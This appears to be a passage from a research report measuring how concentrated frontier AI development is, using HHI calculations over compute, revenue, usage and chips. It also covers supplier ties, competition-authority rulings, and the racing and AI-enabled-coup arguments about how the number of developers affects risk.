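The earliest signal was a company filing for xAI, a computing cluster for DeepSeek, a set of hires for Thinking Machines Lab and a stated aim for Safe Superintelligence. The other three stated their aims soon after their first signals, and these statements took almost no effort to collect. xAI stated its aim 19 months before it released Grok-3, and DeepSeek did so 21 months before it released R1.

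Training compute did worst at the threshold lawmakers have chosen, 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would have missed R1 and flagged Inkling, both errors if the aim is to find near-frontier models. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have flagged xAI by November 2023 and DeepSeek by January 2024 at the latest, about a year or more before their breakthroughs, but it would also have produced a much longer list.

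Hiring and compute deals both flagged Thinking Machines Lab, but its first model did not justify the flag. Later models may, because the company plans bigger training runs and the large computing capacity is not due until 2027. By contrast, Epoch AI's archive of job postings, which covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, would have flagged none of the four.

Four well-known cases, chosen with hindsight, cannot give an error rate for any of these measures. DeepSeek and xAI were included because they succeeded, and all four attracted enough attention for someone to record the dates. To calculate how often a stated aim is a false alarm, we would need a list of every organisation that had announced such an aim by a certain date, including those since forgotten. To calculate how often a measure misses a developer, we would need a list of the developers that surprised people. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone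 maker, might be one. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the index where Inkling scored 25, yet Xiaomi is on none of the six lists of signatories, members, models and compute users.

A fairer test would fix the list before anyone knows the outcome, and there are enough new laboratories to start one now. Ineffable Intelligence, which DeepMind's former head of reinforcement learning David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion before publishing anything. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and has released no public model either. Reflection AI has released one, but it is well behind the leaders. FutureSearch's forecasts, which appear to be largely automated, put the median date for a frontier model at October 2031 for Reflection AI and at 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence. If those dates are roughly right, a monitor that relied on ambition and funding would spend most of a decade tracking laboratories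 that had not yet built a frontier model.

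## Measuring concentration

A count gives every developer the same weight. The count is five whether five developers each have 20% of the total compute or one has 92% and the other four have 2% each. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs each developer's share of a quantity such as compute or revenue, and a formula that combines the shares into one number.

### Three formulas

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the combined share of the k largest firms. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026), a study of news ownership, uses the four largest owners and cites the usual bands, in which a combined share below 40% means low concentration and one above 70% means high concentration. The measure does not reflect how the total is divided among the top firms, so four firms with 20% each score the same as one with 74% and three with 2% each.

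The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) avoids this problem by squaring each share before adding them, which gives large firms more weight:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

effective number of developers = 1 ÷ HHI

Here s₁ is the first firm's share, written as a fraction, and n is the number of firms. Five equal developers have an HHI of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, so their effective number is five. One developer with a 92% share and four with 2% each have an HHI of 0.92² + 4 × 0.02² ≈ 0.848, so their effective number is about 1.2.

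Competition authorities calculate the HHI with percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies it by 10,000. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, a market was highly concentrated if its HHI exceeded 2,500. The December 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, where it had been from 1982 to 2010, according to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026).

These thresholds make sense only for a whole market. The HHI of n firms cannot be lower than 10,000 ÷ n, so any list of five firms has an HHI of at least 2,000 and looks highly concentrated even if all five are the same size.

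### Compute among the five, and in the world

Epoch AI's most recent median estimates put OpenAI at 28% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 26%, Anthropic at 19%, Meta Superintelligence Labs at 16% and SpaceXAI at 10%. The top three together had 73%.

HHI = 0.283² + 0.257² + 0.194² + 0.162² + 0.103² ≈ 0.221

That is 2,210 on the authorities' scale, or 4.5 effective developers, so the five are close to equal. The wide margins of error hardly change this. Choosing lopsided values from within the 90% intervals, with DeepMind at the top of its range and Meta and SpaceXAI at the bottom of theirs, gives 3.8 effective developers, while choosing more even values gives 4.9.

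The index can stay stable while developers change rank. The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives 4.6 effective developers, almost the same as a year later. But over that year, by Epoch AI's medians, OpenAI replaced DeepMind in first place and Anthropic rose from fourth to third.

The results are very different when the denominator is all the world's AI compute. The table uses Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025: about 20 million H100e sold, of which 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

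| Denominator | Largest | Top three | All five | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers (6.1 million H100e) | 28% | 73% | 100% | 2,210 | 4.5 |
| World, 12 million running | 15% | 38% | 51% | 580 or more | 17 or fewer |
| World, 16 million running | 11% | 28% | 38% | 330 or more | 31 or fewer |
| World, 20 million sold | 9% | 23% | 31% | 210 or more | 48 or fewer |

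The world figures are upper and lower limits because nobody knows how the remaining compute is divided. With 16 million H100e running, the effective number of users would be about 31 if thousands of small users shared the rest, and about 14 if users with a million H100e each held the rest.

The 51% combines inconsistent assumptions about how long chips take to install, which explains its apparent conflict with Epoch AI's view that the five developers probably used less than half. The medians for DeepMind and Meta assume a lag of about one quarter. With a two-quarter lag, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running, and the five developers' total would fall to roughly 5.7 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million.

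Both denominators are valid. The first shows how evenly matched the leading developers are, while the second shows how much of the world's capacity they have and how much is left for a newcomer to rent or buy.

### Revenue

Revenue is much more concentrated than compute. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much as those two combined.

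The two published breakdowns of the Chinese total differ mainly in DeepSeek's revenue. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) lists estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion for Moonshot, $800 million for MiniMax and $500 million for DeepSeek. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* ("Do China's six AI leaders earn only 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic?") gives almost identical figures from Epoch AI's report, except that DeepSeek has about $1 billion. Doubling DeepSeek's revenue raises the Chinese total only from 10.0% to 10.5% of the American one. The other figures match so closely that the two breakdowns probably share sources, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

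Using Rhodium's figures, the eight companies have an HHI of about 4,390, or 2.3 effective developers. This calculation excludes Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which do not publish comparable revenue for their laboratories. Measuring shares against a broader market lowers the HHI. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would have just over half of that market and contribute about 1,460 points to the HHI.

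Accounting methods also affect the shares, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. OpenAI has estimated that its own method would have reduced Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. This is a rival's estimate, but applying the same percentage reduction to Anthropic's $65 billion gives about $48 billion, which would reduce its lead over OpenAI from 60% to about 20%.

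Revenue understates the reach of developers that release open-weight models, because other companies can sell access to the same models. In August 2026, Z.ai simultaneously released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were offering the model and Z.ai's share of its use on OpenRouter had dropped from 88% to 22%, although total use had grown by 17%. 张 also reports an estimate that only 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

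### Users and usage

The gap between the countries is smaller when measured by users than by revenue. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to figures from the data firm QuestMobile that 张 cites. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. Doubao has roughly two fifths as many users as ChatGPT, while ByteDance earns a tenth of OpenAI's revenue. The actual gap in users is somewhat wider, because a monthly count includes people who do not return every week. Adding the three Chinese figures together would double-count people, since many use more than one chatbot.

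Usage on OpenRouter reverses the ranking. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity and American developers for 33%, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the top five models were all Chinese at one point that month. The largest provider had a 19% share, and the HHI was near 1,150, equivalent to about nine effective providers.

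*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for running language models, finds a market almost twice as concentrated. The market's HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek reached 13%. The study classifies the 2026 market as "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines, but an HHI of 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

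OpenRouter is probably the less representative of the two. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they probably care more than most about price. A company that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI does not appear in its figures. *Artificial Intelligence* cautions that the data come from one platform and are not a census.

### Downloads, models and chips

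Downloads from Hugging Face have become less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI dominated at first, but that developers outside the top 20 then increased their share from 20% to more than half.

Download figures are good evidence about open models but not about the frontier, because Claude and the main GPT models can't be downloaded. Anthropic could release the world's best model without changing the figures. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a million customers or none.

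Counting the models each organisation produces gives the lowest concentration of any measure. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates an HHI of around 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to 20 developers of equal size. This measure gives a small laboratory's only model the same weight as a model used by a billion people.

Grouping the same kind of data by country gives a higher HHI, about 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. Two countries that split the market equally would score 5,000, and a score of 5,539 requires the leading country to have about two thirds of the models. This contradicts the study's description of the United States and China as close to each other in output.

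Chip ownership is more concentrated than chip use, and its concentration is increasing. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Even if the other four had split the rest of that 71% equally, the HHI would have been at least 1,150, which means there were fewer than nine effective owners.

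The table compares the results. All of them are defensible answers to the question of how concentrated AI development is.

| Basis | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Chip ownership | December 2025 | 1,150 or more | 9 or fewer |
| Market for running models | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
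| Compute used by Epoch AI's five | December 2025 | 2,210 | 4.5 |
| Revenue of eight developers | September 2026 | 4,390 | 2.3 |
| Frontier models, by country | 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

China's position depends even more on the measure used, and a selective choice can support the claim that it is far behind or that it has already won. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the country's AI investment at 15% to 20% of the American level. China's six leading firms earn 10% as much as two American ones, but Chinese models handle two thirds of the traffic on OpenRouter.

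### Two firms growing faster than the world

Concentration could rise quickly if the leaders keep adding compute faster than everyone else. Epoch AI illustrates this with two firms, meant to resemble OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20% of the world's compute between them. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, so each year their share is multiplied by 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33:

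time to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 years

The two firms' combined share would be 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. The HHI rises faster than their share because it squares each firm's share. If the two firms are equal in size, they contribute 200 points at the start, 800 at 40% and 3,200 at 80%.

The calculation starts from a realistic figure, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, and it stops making sense after 5.6 years, when the two firms' share would exceed 100% of the world's compute.

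The growth rates are also unlikely to last. The fourfold rate comes from two years of OpenAI's history, and small changes to it have a large effect on the doubling time. At 3.5-fold growth, the share would take 4.5 years to double. Much of the remaining compute is under long-term contract to other customers. Once the two firms' share is large enough, they can no longer expand by taking chips from others and have to wait for the industry to make more. By then, continued fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres, which is already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

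The illustration shows that the low shares in the world table could be temporary, but it can't establish whether or when two developers will dominate.

### Suppliers, investors and rivals

All of these calculations wrongly treat the developers as independent of one another. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all train their own models, but Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI and rents it computing capacity, and Google and Amazon have done the same with Anthropic.

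These ties can weaken competition. A supplier that is short of chips must choose between its own laboratory and its customers. An investor profits when a developer it has funded wins business, even if the investor's own products lose that business. Suppliers also learn a good deal about their customers' plans, because developers have to order capacity long before they train a model.

Some of the ties are revenue-sharing agreements. When a business uses Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic reportedly gives the cloud company around half of the gross margin. According to Epoch AI, these payments totaled $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Microsoft until April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of revenue from the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

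Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a direct competitor that built the sites for its own models. The rental costs $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud compute in 2025. SpaceX also has a deal with Google and has agreed to rent chips to Reflection AI for $150 million a month. About two fifths of SpaceX's capacity is going to other developers, based on the size of the Colossus sites in mid-2026.

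This makes both companies less independent. Anthropic relies on a rival for some of its capacity, and SpaceX has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. But Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so SpaceX could slow it down but not stop it. OpenAI has also added Google and Amazon to its suppliers. Having more suppliers makes each developer less dependent on any one of them, while linking more of the industry's companies to each other.

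The HHI can show roughly how much the ties might matter. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If Google controlled Anthropic outright, the HHI for the five developers' compute would rise by 2 × 25.7 × 19.4, or about 1,000 points, from about 2,210 to 3,210. The effective number of developers would fall from 4.5 to 3.1. Google does not control Anthropic, so the true HHI is somewhere between those two values. Economists use a modified HHI to account for partial ownership, but calculating it requires knowing the size of each stake and how much influence it carries.

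Another approach is to map relationships between companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) began with 36 model providers and traced their established ties with other companies. The model part of the network includes 1,204 companies, but its effective number is below 36. The study counts each company's relationships, not the money involved, and its authors expect that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration. Starting from the 36 providers also guarantees that they look central.

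### What competition authorities found

Authorities in the United States and Britain have examined these partnerships. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents, and found that the cloud companies had received equity, shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

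FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, raise the cost of switching to another cloud, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lack. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a wider view in April 2024. It identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It then considered whether particular deals were mergers in all but name:

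| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024: cleared | Hiring the team counted as a merger, but did not threaten competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no power to investigate | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no power to investigate | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no power to investigate | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not gained control |

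Three of the four decisions concern whether the CMA had jurisdiction, so they don't establish that the partnerships are harmless. The Microsoft and OpenAI decision comes closest to answering whether two partners should count as one developer or two. The CMA considered them separate companies but found that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy.

### When more racers mean more danger

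Competition authorities generally assume that more competitors are better. This is disputed for advanced AI, because a developer that fears losing may spend less time on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised this worry in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

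A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows everyone's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader is therefore safe from being overtaken only if:

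s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the expected lead, which is μ ÷ (n + 1), where μ is the full range of capability and n is the number of teams. The expected lead is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

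The model's equations give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster in every case shown. The risk falls when enmity is lower and when capability matters more. The race is safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. But at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know only their own capability run a higher risk than teams that know everyone's.

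However, adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low. At an enmity of 0.05, the chance of disaster falls from 37% with two teams to 31% with five. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can take more precautions without falling behind.

The percentages are not estimates for the real world, because the model assumes a single winner, a single choice of safety level and no regulator, customers or agreements between teams. Real developers release models repeatedly and can lose business or face lawsuits over an accident. Some safety work may also improve their products, in which case it doesn't make them lose the race.

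Even if its assumptions hold, the model doesn't support using the HHI as a measure of danger. If Meta and SpaceXAI stopped developing models, leaving three developers, the HHI for compute would rise from 2,210 to 3,410, but OpenAI would still be only about 10% ahead of DeepMind. If compute measured capability and everyone knew the figures, the leader would have no more room to take precautions than before.

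### When fewer developers mean more power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the opposing argument that a small number of developers could gain too much power, even if their AI works exactly as they intend. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work without refusing. The danger is greatest when a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which is more likely if one developer is far ahead.

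When several developers are at a similar level, none has capabilities that the others lack. Each can use its own models to detect what a rival is doing, and customers or governments can switch to another developer. Staff who object to a project also have somewhere else to work.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson applied this reasoning to a proposal to merge the Western developers. They concluded that a merger would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure how it would affect racing, because it would end the rivalry between Western companies but might also push China to race harder.

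Much of the disagreement is about how bad it would be for one developer to win safely. In the race model, a safe victory is the best outcome for the winner and, when enmity is low, nearly as good for everyone else. Davidson and his colleagues think it could end in a dictatorship. Someone who shares that fear would set enmity close to 1, and the model would then also predict a more dangerous race. Both arguments can be right, because rivals may cut corners out of fear of what the winner would do.

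They also disagree about what can restrain a developer. Several competitors are less dangerous than the race model suggests if governments can enforce safety rules, and a single winner is less dangerous than Davidson and his colleagues fear if governments can also control a dominant developer. A government would find it harder to control a developer whose models it depends on for its own work.

The ties between developers weaken the case for relying on competition as a check. Three cloud companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, and the leading developers rent from several of the same suppliers. If one supplier stopped serving two or three of them, it would remove several checks at once, but the count of developers would not change until those developers ran out of compute.
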